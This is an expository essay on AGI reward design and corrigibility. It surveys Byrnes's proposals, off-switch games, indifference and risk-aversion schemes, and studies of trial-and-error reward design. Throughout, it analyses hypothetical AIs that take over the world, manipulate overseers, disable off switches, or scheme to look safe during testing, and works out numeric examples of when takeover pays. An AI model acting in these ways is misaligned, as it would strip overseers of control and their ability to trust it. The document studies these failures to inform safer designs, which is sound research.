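Byrnes calls the most direct approach "controlled AGI". The developers decide what they want the AGI to want, and then try to build an AGI that wants it. They would replace the brain's assessors for sugar and goosebumps with ones that rate each plan on questions like these:

- Am I being helpful?
- Does the plan leave my own code, learning and motives alone?
- Does it avoid deceiving, manipulating or hurting anyone?
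- Would an ethical person plausibly do this?
- Is its impact low, by ordinary common sense?

Other assessors could rate progress on a task, such as designing a better solar panel. The AGI might then pursue only plans that matched both "I am being helpful" and "there will be less global warming". Byrnes isn't sure the task assessors are necessary, since a helpful AGI would work on global warming anyway if its supervisor did.

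He uses the question about an ethical person to try to deal with loopholes. It allows only plans that resemble things good people do, so the programmers don't have to think of every trick in advance, as they would with a list of forbidden acts. He doesn't expect the question to be enough by itself.

Byrnes wants an early AGI to treat harm that it causes as much worse than harm it had no part in. People already make this distinction, and it is fairly hard to evade. Someone who builds a robot to rob a bank is still to blame for the robbery. An AGI with this preference would tend to do nothing when it was unsure.

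The reward code for all this would be short, because it only has to read the assessors' outputs and combine them. But each output matches its label only if someone has trained the assessor correctly. Byrnes says he knows of no good plan for that, and doesn't think anyone else has one.

### A paperclip-maker that leaves people in charge

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives a simpler version with two assessors. The AI thinks of a plan and rates how well it matches "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips". It also rates how well the plan matches "the humans will remain in control". Then it combines the ratings, perhaps as a weighted average:

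score = w × p + (1 − w) × h

Here p is the rating for paperclips, h is the rating for human control, and w is the weight on paperclips. Byrnes gives no numbers, so the ones below are only an illustration.

| Plan | p | h | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run an ordinary factory | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.67 |
| B: take over the world | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.796 |

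The AI runs the factory when the weights are equal, but takes over when the weight on paperclips is 0.8. Plan A scores 0.93 higher on control and 0.39 lower on paperclips, so the choice switches at a paperclip weight w of about 0.70, where 0.93 × (1 − w) = 0.39 × w.

A designer who knew both plans could choose a safe weight, but a more capable AI will think of other plans. Suppose it could use skilful, slightly misleading arguments to persuade people to give it most of the world's steel. If this plan got 0.95 for paperclips and 0.75 for control, it would score 0.85 at equal weights and beat the factory. The designer could require a control rating of at least 0.9, which would rule out both the takeover and the persuasion. The AI would then look for the plan with the most paperclips among those rated just above 0.9, and would tend to find plans that the control assessor had overrated.

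Byrnes argues that the AI wouldn't choose to rewrite itself to stop being corrigible, because the plan to do so would get a terrible rating for control. This argument doesn't cover changes that the AI makes by accident. He also accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them than a corrigible one, but he thinks any safe design has to live with this kind of disadvantage. For example, an AI that must keep people alive has fewer options than one that can remove the oxygen from the air to stop its machines rusting.

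A commenter found the proposal much too vague. The commenter asked whether an AI that gives human control enough weight to be safe would still be useful. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on corrigibility for longer and more concretely without finding a solution, so the commenter wanted Byrnes to write his idea in mathematics and try it in a toy environment. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise the fuzzy concepts his idea relies on, although people use such concepts all the time. He had meant to rebut an argument that the approach was doomed, and did not claim to have a plan that would work. That is a reasonable defence of the idea as a research direction, but it leaves "the humans will remain in control" without a formal definition.

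### Why control is not an end state

Suppose an AI judges plans only by what the world is like in 2100. In one history, people govern themselves throughout. In another, the AI seizes power in 2030, rules for sixty years and then hands power back. If both histories lead to the same world in 2100, the AI has to rate them equally, even though humans remain in control only in the first and merely end up in control in the second.

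This matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to care about future states of the world, and thinks corrigibility goes against the nature of such agents. Part of the background is an argument about a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and so on all evening. If she cares only about which pizza she ends up with, she is wasting money by her own standards. An agent that cares about outcomes can avoid such waste by ranking them consistently and pursuing the best one.

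Byrnes points out that the customer may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth and not care about pizza, in which case she is buying cheap entertainment. Rohin Shah made the general point in 2018 that any behaviour could be ideal for an agent with the right preferences about whole histories. Accepting correction is therefore not necessarily a mistake that a smarter agent would outgrow. But Shah's point applies to every other behaviour too, so it doesn't help a designer produce a preference for accepting correction.

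An AI could have a preference about future states that favors people being in control at every moment, and still take control itself, because adding up moments lets it trade some for others. Suppose such an AI sees a 5% chance that people will lose control for the next thousand years, and could remove the risk by ruling for ten years itself. It would expect to lose ten years of human control and save fifty, so it would take over. To prevent this, the AI has to care specifically about not taking control itself.

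A commenter described an AI that most prefers that nobody press its off switch, next that someone press it and the AI turn off, and least that someone press it and nothing happen. These preferences sound corrigible, but they give the AI a reason to manipulate people into leaving the switch alone. The commenter thinks people want the switch to work if they choose to press it, whether or not they ever do. A reward for events can't easily express this, because most of the relevant presses never happen. An assessor that read the AGI's plans might do better, if it could recognise a plan that would make the switch useless.

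### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues tried to make a robot deferential without giving it a special drive to defer. In their framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (also called an assistance game), a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot learns about it from what the person does.

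Their off-switch game shows why this might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to a person with probability q and −10 otherwise. If it acts at once, the expected value is 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. It can also wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A person who knows what she wants will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 10q. If q is 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot leaves the switch alone because the person knows better than it does whether the action is good.

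Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10q − 0.1 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 1, and acting is better when q is above 0.9. A robot that is 99% sure expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from waiting, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

As the robot learns more about the person, it becomes more certain of what the person wants, and its reason to defer disappears. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes gives the extreme example of an AI that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer. It might resist being switched off, kill the overseer, take his brain apart to learn exactly which future he preferred, and then bring that future about.

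Someone has to program the robot's assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals their wishes. If those assumptions are wrong, more observation can make the robot surer of the wrong answer. People would need the off switch most in that case, so losing it would matter more than if the robot had become sure of the right answer.

Engineers can run assistance games in small environments, where the program specifies which object is the person and what she might want. If an AGI starts with an empty world-model, they would first have to find what represents the person in the model it learns. Byrnes also suspects that a brain-like AGI would be incompatible with this kind of learning, and that algorithms compatible with it would be much less powerful.

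### Paying an agent to accept correction

Stuart Armstrong's "indifference" method removes an agent's incentive to influence whether someone switches it off. Suppose an agent expects a further reward of 10 if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off. The code gives it 10 whenever someone presses the off switch, so it no longer gains by preventing the press.

A reward that makes the agent indifferent to being switched off could be written in code, because a computer can easily detect a switch press and the value function already estimates future reward. But the reward has to match that estimate. If it were higher, the agent would try to get itself switched off. Even with the right reward, the agent wouldn't meet Byrnes's definition, which requires it to repair a broken switch, because it wouldn't care whether the switch worked.

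Rubi Hudson's "corrigibility transformation", from *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, applies a related idea to changes in an agent's goal. The agent predicts how much reward it would earn if it could block the change at no cost. If it accepts the change, the code gives it reward based on that prediction. Suppose the agent is halfway through a job worth 10 units of reward when its programmer wants to change its goal. Accepting earns it the same 10 units as refusing would, so it gains nothing by refusing. It still has a reason to work well before the change, because good work raises the predicted reward.

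Of the proposals so far, this transformation comes closest to general reward code for deference. The reader who recommended it to Byrnes called the empirical evidence for it very weak, because it came from toy models. The transformation also assumes that the agent follows causal decision theory, judging each action by what it would cause, and it works only if the agent is really trying to maximize its reward.

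That last condition is a serious obstacle for a brain-like AGI, because it chooses plans by its learned values. The AGI that wanted to cure cancer wouldn't accept reprogramming in exchange for a reward it had never learned to want. Developers could keep training the AGI until it cared mainly about reward, but it might then prefer to seize the reward signal. The method therefore seems to need an agent that pursues reward as the code defines it and has no interest in tampering with the code.

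Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. They show that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves its user's autonomy and avoids harming the user. Their definition gives designers a clearer target. But corrigibility, as they describe it, requires following instructions without inappropriately influencing the person who gives them, and a designer would still have to connect "inappropriately influencing" to something in the AGI's world-model.

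### An AI that prefers a sure thing

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley (2026) suggest making AIs averse to risk. Such an AI might still have bad values, but it would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on a takeover. A version of this preference, called constant absolute risk aversion, looks like this:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100)

Here x is the AI's total wealth in dollars, u is how much the AI values it, and the 100 is arbitrary. A guaranteed $500 has a value of 0.993, while all the money in the world has a value of almost exactly 1. A rebellion with a 99% chance of winning everything and a 1% chance of leaving the AI with nothing has a value of 0.99, so the AI takes the $500. An AI that valued every dollar equally would rebel even if its chance of winning were tiny.

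The formula is one line of code, but the programmer has to apply it to the AI's total wealth. If the code calculated a separate reward for each payment, a thousand payments of $500 would give a total reward of 993, and the AI would seek as many payments as it could get. The AI's learned values would also have to follow the same curve for amounts far larger than any in its training.

The payment must also be reliable. If the AI thought there was a 1% chance that people would break their promise, the $500 would be worth only about 0.983, and the AI would rebel. Bostrom's AI that wanted secret strings of numbers had a similarly small margin.

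In a 2026 discussion with a commenter who favoured the idea, Byrnes argued that such offers work only while people control the AI's resources. An AI with a hundred copies of itself on a hundred servers, each with its own income, has no particular reason to care about another $500. Keeping AIs under that much control would also be expensive, because companies could earn enormous sums by letting them act freely.

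Byrnes also described a dilemma about asking such an AI to protect the world from other AIs. If people carry out only plans that they understand and like, the AI has a reason to offer an appealing plan even if a less appealing one would work better. If they approve everything, the AI can escape, and a risk-free escape is worth more to it than any payment. The commenter conceded that this was a flaw, but thought that AIs allowed to act freely could probably defend the world well enough. Byrnes replied that an AI released this way would itself be out of control. Risk aversion looks more promising for tasks where people can check the result and the AI has no easy way to escape.

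### Would a little deference lead to more?

Christiano argued in 2017 that developers may not need to get deference exactly right, because there is "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". An AGI that mostly wanted to be helpful would realise that people wanted it to be more helpful, so it would ask for corrections and try to improve its own motives. Its errors would shrink over time, much as a ball placed anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom.

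Suppose new experiences add 0.1 units of error to the AGI's motives each month, while corrections remove half of the existing error. The error settles at 0.2, where corrections remove as much each month as new experiences add. The basin is broad because the error settles there whether it starts at 0.5 or at 5.

Byrnes objects that some errors affect the correction process itself. An AGI could become less inclined to examine its own motives, or get a slightly wrong idea of what it means for a person to want something. If corrections removed only 5% of the error each month, the error would settle at 2, ten times as high. A further loss of self-examination would raise it again. We can't tell from the calculation or the argument how likely this is, but a designer would still need some evidence that the AGI would stay willing to ask for correction.

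Max Harms, another defender of corrigibility, thinks it should be the AI's only goal. In a summary of an interview with him, Robert Wiblin explains that Harms would give the AI no moral values and no separate goal of avoiding harm. Developers would reward it for behaviour such as being willing to shut itself down or give up power. Earlier approaches treated corrigibility as a limit on some other goal, such as making the world good, and that goal gave the AI a reason to resist correction.

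In the paperclip example, Harms's plan sets w to 0, so the takeover scores 0.02 against 0.95 for the alternative, and a somewhat better argument for paperclips can't change that. The AI would make paperclips only because people asked it to. Designers would no longer have to choose a weight, but they would still have to teach the AI the concept. Rewards for giving up power could teach an AI to do so only while it was too weak to refuse. And an AI with no moral values of its own would depend entirely on the values of whoever controlled it.

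Byrnes's 2026 objections are partly about what the AGI would want. An AGI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, while one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to manipulate them until they approve, perhaps by brainwashing. A version of Approval Reward could instead make the AGI take pride in being a good helper. But most people don't find it helpful when an assistant keeps pressing a point after they have said they disagree, so Byrnes expects this AGI to give in too easily as well.

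These objections matter less for work that people can check. A flattering AGI could still do useful engineering if its bridges had to pass a load test. Byrnes considers this reply, but he doubts that any checkable task would address what he sees as the main danger, that someone else will soon build an uncontrolled superintelligence. He assumes that people will have only months or a few years after the first brain-like AGI to prevent this. Someone who expects slower progress could give much more weight to a safe assistant that does ordinary work.

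He also suspects that corrigibility depends on a confused picture of agency. People ordinarily think of their choices as free, and of manipulation as somebody else interfering with those choices. But any honest explanation also changes what the listener will do. An AGI that could predict the effect of every possible wording would have to choose among the effects, even if all the wordings were true. It might find no clear line between informing people and steering them. People still manage with the distinction every day, but none of them can predict other people that well.

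### An AGI that argues back

Byrnes's preferred alternative is an AGI that wants to work out what is true and tell people, even when they don't want to hear it. It would have read-only access to books and websites, think about how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, and discuss the options with people. He compares it to a disagreeable nerd and admits that it would resemble him. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the other plans he knows of are worse.

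This drive isn't foreign to humans, since it would grow from the dislike of confusion and pride in honesty that he hopes to copy from people. A programmer could write code for a small part of it. Instead of rewarding surprise, the code could reward the AGI for reducing its prediction error:

r = old error − new error

The curious agent would then get no reward for watching the flickering lamp that had fascinated it, because watching longer doesn't improve its predictions. But this reward wouldn't make the AGI study anything important or share what it had learned. Those motives would still depend on the social drives, which nobody has written code for.

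Building a truth-seeking AGI has an advantage over building one that seeks approval, because it doesn't depend on people recognising a good answer. AI safety experts disagree about which plans would work, so at least some of them must find wrong plans convincing. An AGI that only wanted to please them could exploit this. A truth-seeking AGI would try to find out which plan was right, though it could also be wrong or get stuck.

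People might also ignore the AGI's advice. Byrnes thinks it could first earn their trust by making good forecasts or proving theorems. Great skill at persuasion would help too, but it would make any flaw in the AGI's motives more dangerous, since the AGI could persuade people of almost anything. The AGI might need to do dangerous research to understand the danger. In that case, Byrnes would want it to explain the problem and let people decide.

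How much the AGI cares about the future would also matter. It may spend its time on interesting but unimportant questions if it cares too little, or escape and deal with the problem alone if it cares too much. Byrnes thinks some people, including himself, are in between, because he wants the future to go well but wouldn't want to be a benevolent dictator. His example shows that this balance is possible in a person who has no realistic chance of becoming one.

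He has also considered building an AGI that would act on its conclusions without permission. He thinks it would be better at stopping dangerous AIs, but it would probably escape human control permanently, and its idea of a good future would have to be right. He prefers the adviser, but recognises that it could also decide to act without permission. An adviser that believed people were about to make a fatal mistake would still need a reason to let them decide, and a love of truth doesn't provide one.

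## How could a reward design be tested before a mistake is irreversible?

Before relying on an adviser that loved the truth, its developers would want to know whether it would leave decisions to people. Engineers usually answer such questions about today's agents by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, edit the reward and train again. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". He thinks it explains why researchers get so many impressive results despite Goodhart's law.

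### How well the loop works today

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then studied the practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

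The researchers compared 5,196 of these reward functions while varying the learning rate, the discount factor and the learning algorithm. The functions' ranking under one set-up was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another. A reward function that works well may therefore suit only the learner its designer tested it on.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the game. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward function to their choice of algorithm and settings. More worryingly, 53% wrote a reward function whose highest-scoring behaviour wasn't the task. The researchers attribute some of these mistakes to experts scoring how good each situation is without accounting for the learner adding up those scores over time.

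For example, a reward function that seems to rank states sensibly can still make an agent do better by never eating. Suppose an expert gives 1 for each step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 if it is only hungry, and −1 if it is both. The agent walks six steps from the water to the food while hungry, eats for four steps, and walks back hungry and thirsty for six. The trip earns 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 − 6 × 1 = 1. If the agent instead stands by the water for the same 16 steps and drinks whenever it gets thirsty, it earns about 6.

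Published reward functions for self-driving cars have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 projects and proposed eight sanity checks. One check is for rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of a good outcome, and 13 of the 19 projects had them. One of those projects penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

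Another check is whether the reward function agrees with people about which of two drives is better. The researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They could calculate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher score.

A third check measures how much risk the code allows. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, and a crash halfway subtracts P. A parked car scores 0, a completed trip 10 and a crash 5 − P. If P is 3, a crash scores 2, which is better than staying parked. If P is 15, a crash scores −10, so a car that crashes on half its trips, or once every 15 kilometres, averages the same score as a parked one. In this example, driving outscores staying parked only if the car averages more than P kilometres per crash, so a designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres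 needs a penalty of a million.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed a crash rate 2,000 times as high as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers, although one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small, because a system that crashes constantly early in training might otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

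They found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these projects, perhaps because most of the designers had used trial and error and would have noticed them. All eight teams that described their design process had used this method. Trial and error seems good at removing behaviour that looks wrong, but a designer can watch a car drive well for hours without learning that its reward function would give an acceptable score to driving that caused a crash every few kilometres.

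Language models can now run much of the loop of writing, testing and revising reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agent trained with the best function succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded. The system kept the best function and had the model revise it using feedback from training.

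The paper also tested whether high scores meant good behaviour. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on his arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, and the raters' judgments of task success correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm movements but only 0.36 for patient-care tasks. The study was small, with only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper, but a third rater would have had the same trouble seeing the force.

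### Testing the code before the agent

The sanity check that compares two car trips can be done without training a self-driving car. A programmer could check an AGI's reward code the same way, by writing down one history in which the AGI reports a failed experiment and another in which it hides the failure and gets praised. If the code scores the second history higher, she has found a fault without putting anyone at risk.

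*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric of how well a reward function's rankings match a person's preferences. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what she believes. Choosing what to compare is a larger problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no automatic framework for validating driving rewards, and calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in such a complex domain.

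*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an automated method that searches for environments in which a proposed reward function might go wrong. In one of them, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A designer who tested only difficult-looking traffic would probably have missed this case. In experiments with a simulated designer, the method recovered better reward functions than testing on random or difficult environments did.

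All these methods examine the reward function, not the values an agent learns from it. CoinRun's reward function would have passed, because it rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues had to train an agent and move the coin to find out that the agent had learned to run to the right.

### Why the loop might stop working

Byrnes expects developers to lose the option of testing a reward design by training an agent and watching it. A good planner prepares for things that could go wrong, as someone packs a lunch if the cafeteria might be closed. An agent with the wrong goal would see an edit from its programmers as a problem to prepare for, as it was for the AGI that wanted to cure cancer.

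The simplest way for an agent to prepare for being edited is to scheme, so that the programmers see nothing wrong when they train it and have no reason to edit it.

More testing can give false confidence. Suppose developers try 100 reward designs. Ninety produce agents that visibly misbehave, five produce agents with good motives, and five produce agents that behave well only until they have a safe chance to misbehave. The developers reject the ninety, but half of the remaining ten are dangerous, and repeating the same tests won't change that.

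Byrnes expects demonstrations and profits to keep improving for quite a while even if nobody makes progress on alignment. Past some level of capability, he expects the same methods to suddenly threaten human survival. He thinks people might lose control all at once, because an AGI might wait to seize power until it was reasonably confident of success, as people planning a coup usually do.

However, many coups fail, which is the best reason to expect a warning. If agents become more capable and better at deception gradually, some early agent will overestimate its chances and get caught lying clumsily or trying to copy itself. Its developers could then study it, change the reward and check whether the change still works in a slightly more capable successor. On this view, developers could keep correcting the reward because the first agents to resist correction would lack the skill to succeed.

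Existing experiments don't settle whether a faulty reward function would give developers enough warning. When Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of increasing capacity on faulty rewards, behaviour changed suddenly in four of nine cases, which is some evidence against gradual warnings. But those agents weren't hiding anything, so their developers could have seen the change as soon as it happened. A warning is also useful only if developers have time to act on it. In a dialogue in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's pessimist expects brain-like AGI to advance much more abruptly than language models have.

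If developers can use the warnings, they should see many clumsy attempts at deception before any skilled ones, and their fixes should keep working as agents become more capable. If Byrnes is right, there may be few clumsy attempts, or the fixes may mostly teach agents to deceive more carefully. A fall in the number of incidents would fit both views, so it wouldn't show which is right.

Developers could learn more by training some agents to conceal a bad motive and asking colleagues to identify those agents. If the colleagues did worse as the agents became more capable, developers would have a reason to stop relying on the loop. Their success would be only partly reassuring, because a planted motive may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

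### Worlds that don't mention the outside

Jacob Cannell has proposed testing brain-like AGIs in a "simbox", a simulated world whose inhabitants don't know that anything exists outside it. An agent that doesn't know it has programmers can't plan around their edits or behave well to impress them. Developers could watch it for a whole simulated lifetime, change the reward code and start again. They could also make one agent king and see how it treated its subjects, which would be much more dangerous to try in the real world.

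The agent's ignorance makes the test informative, but it also limits what the test can cover. Developers would have to leave computers out of the simulated world, along with most human writing that mentions them, but an AGI that does engineering has to understand computers. Once the agent learned about computers, it would also learn that its world was a simulation and that people had been watching. Its old concepts of neighbours and strangers might not extend to these people. An agent that rules kindly as king in the simulation is also encouraging evidence, but its subjects are about as intelligent as it is.

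Developers could also use a simulation with many agents to search for good social rewards. They would run the outer-loop search that Singh and colleagues studied, but give every agent in a group the same reward function and score how well the group lived together.

Such a search could easily select for the wrong motive. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of benefit by helping another agent, which gains 3, and there is an 80% chance that the other agent will later return the favour. An agent that cares only about itself expects 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 from helping, so it helps. An agent that also values the other's benefit at half its own expects 1.4 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.9, so it helps too. Both kinds would build a flourishing society. If they then met people who had nothing to offer them, the selfish agent would expect −1 from helping and would stop, while the sympathetic one would expect 0.5 and continue.

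Developers could add strangers who can never return a favour to the simulation, to test whether an AGI is kind only when it expects something back. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved the coin in a video game to see whether an agent had learned to pursue it. But the developers would still be testing kindness toward simulated agents. If the reward code recognised those agents by some feature that people lack, the search could produce an AGI that was sincerely kind to other AGIs but indifferent to humans.

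### People as a completed experiment

People grow up with somewhat different innate drives, so researchers can study the effects of those differences without taking a risk. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes compares the genes that set the strength of these drives to adjustable numbers in an AGI's source code, and adult personality to the trained model. He plans to look for drive strengths that would explain the personality differences described in the large literature on the subject. If researchers knew why some adults care about the truth while others say what people want to hear, they would have a better idea of which numbers to change in the AGI's code.

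Evidence from people has a great advantage over a simulation, because people learn for decades in the real world. But nobody can measure the strength of a person's drives directly. A researcher who infers weak sympathy from callous behaviour can't then use weak sympathy to explain that behaviour. Differences in behaviour may also come from genes that affect how fast people learn or how well they control their attention, and Byrnes accepts that culture matters too. He says the detailed understanding he wants doesn't exist yet.

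Human variation also covers only a small part of the range of reward functions a programmer could write. Some people have very little sympathy, but nobody has grown up without a body, or with no spite and ten times the usual curiosity. Even a well-established finding about people, such as the finding that stronger sympathy makes them more generous, might not hold for an agent that could change everyone's feelings at will.

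### How strong should sympathy be?

Byrnes hopes that Sympathy Reward can be made strong enough to matter without crowding out everything else. He calls the right strength an open question. It would be hard to find by testing, as a small invented example suggests.

Let s be how much an AGI values each unit of someone's pleasure. Suppose giving a woman help that she wants brings her 5 units, and the AGI subtracts 1 for its effort, so it rates this plan at 5s − 1. Drugging her against her will brings her 20 units for the same effort, but the AGI subtracts another 10 because it takes pride in respecting her wishes, so it rates this plan at 20s − 11. The AGI does nothing if s is below 0.2, helps her if s is between 0.2 and about 0.67, and drugs her if s is higher.

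A developer who tried s = 0.5 would be satisfied. But if the AGI gets better at chemistry and its drug can bring her more than 25 units of pleasure, it will prefer drugging her to helping her, although nobody has changed the code. When the drug reaches 100 units, drugging her becomes attractive at any s above 0.11, while helping her is still worth the effort only once s reaches 0.2, so no workable value of s is left.

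The developer could cap the contribution of sympathy at, say, 9. Drugging her would then score at most 9 − 11 = −2, however good the drug was. The cap works as long as the AGI keeps rating the violation of her wishes at −10. If it came to rate the violation as half as bad, the plan would score 3 and beat the 1.5 it gets for helping. The AGI's learned values may also weigh pleasure and respect differently from the rewards, which are all the developer controls.

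Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and increasing it slowly, since a car can practise in a simulator until the penalty reaches its full value. Increasing an AGI's sympathy in the same way could be riskier. An AGI with too little sympathy would still have its other goals, and if it were already capable enough to resist, its developers might not be able to increase the sympathy.
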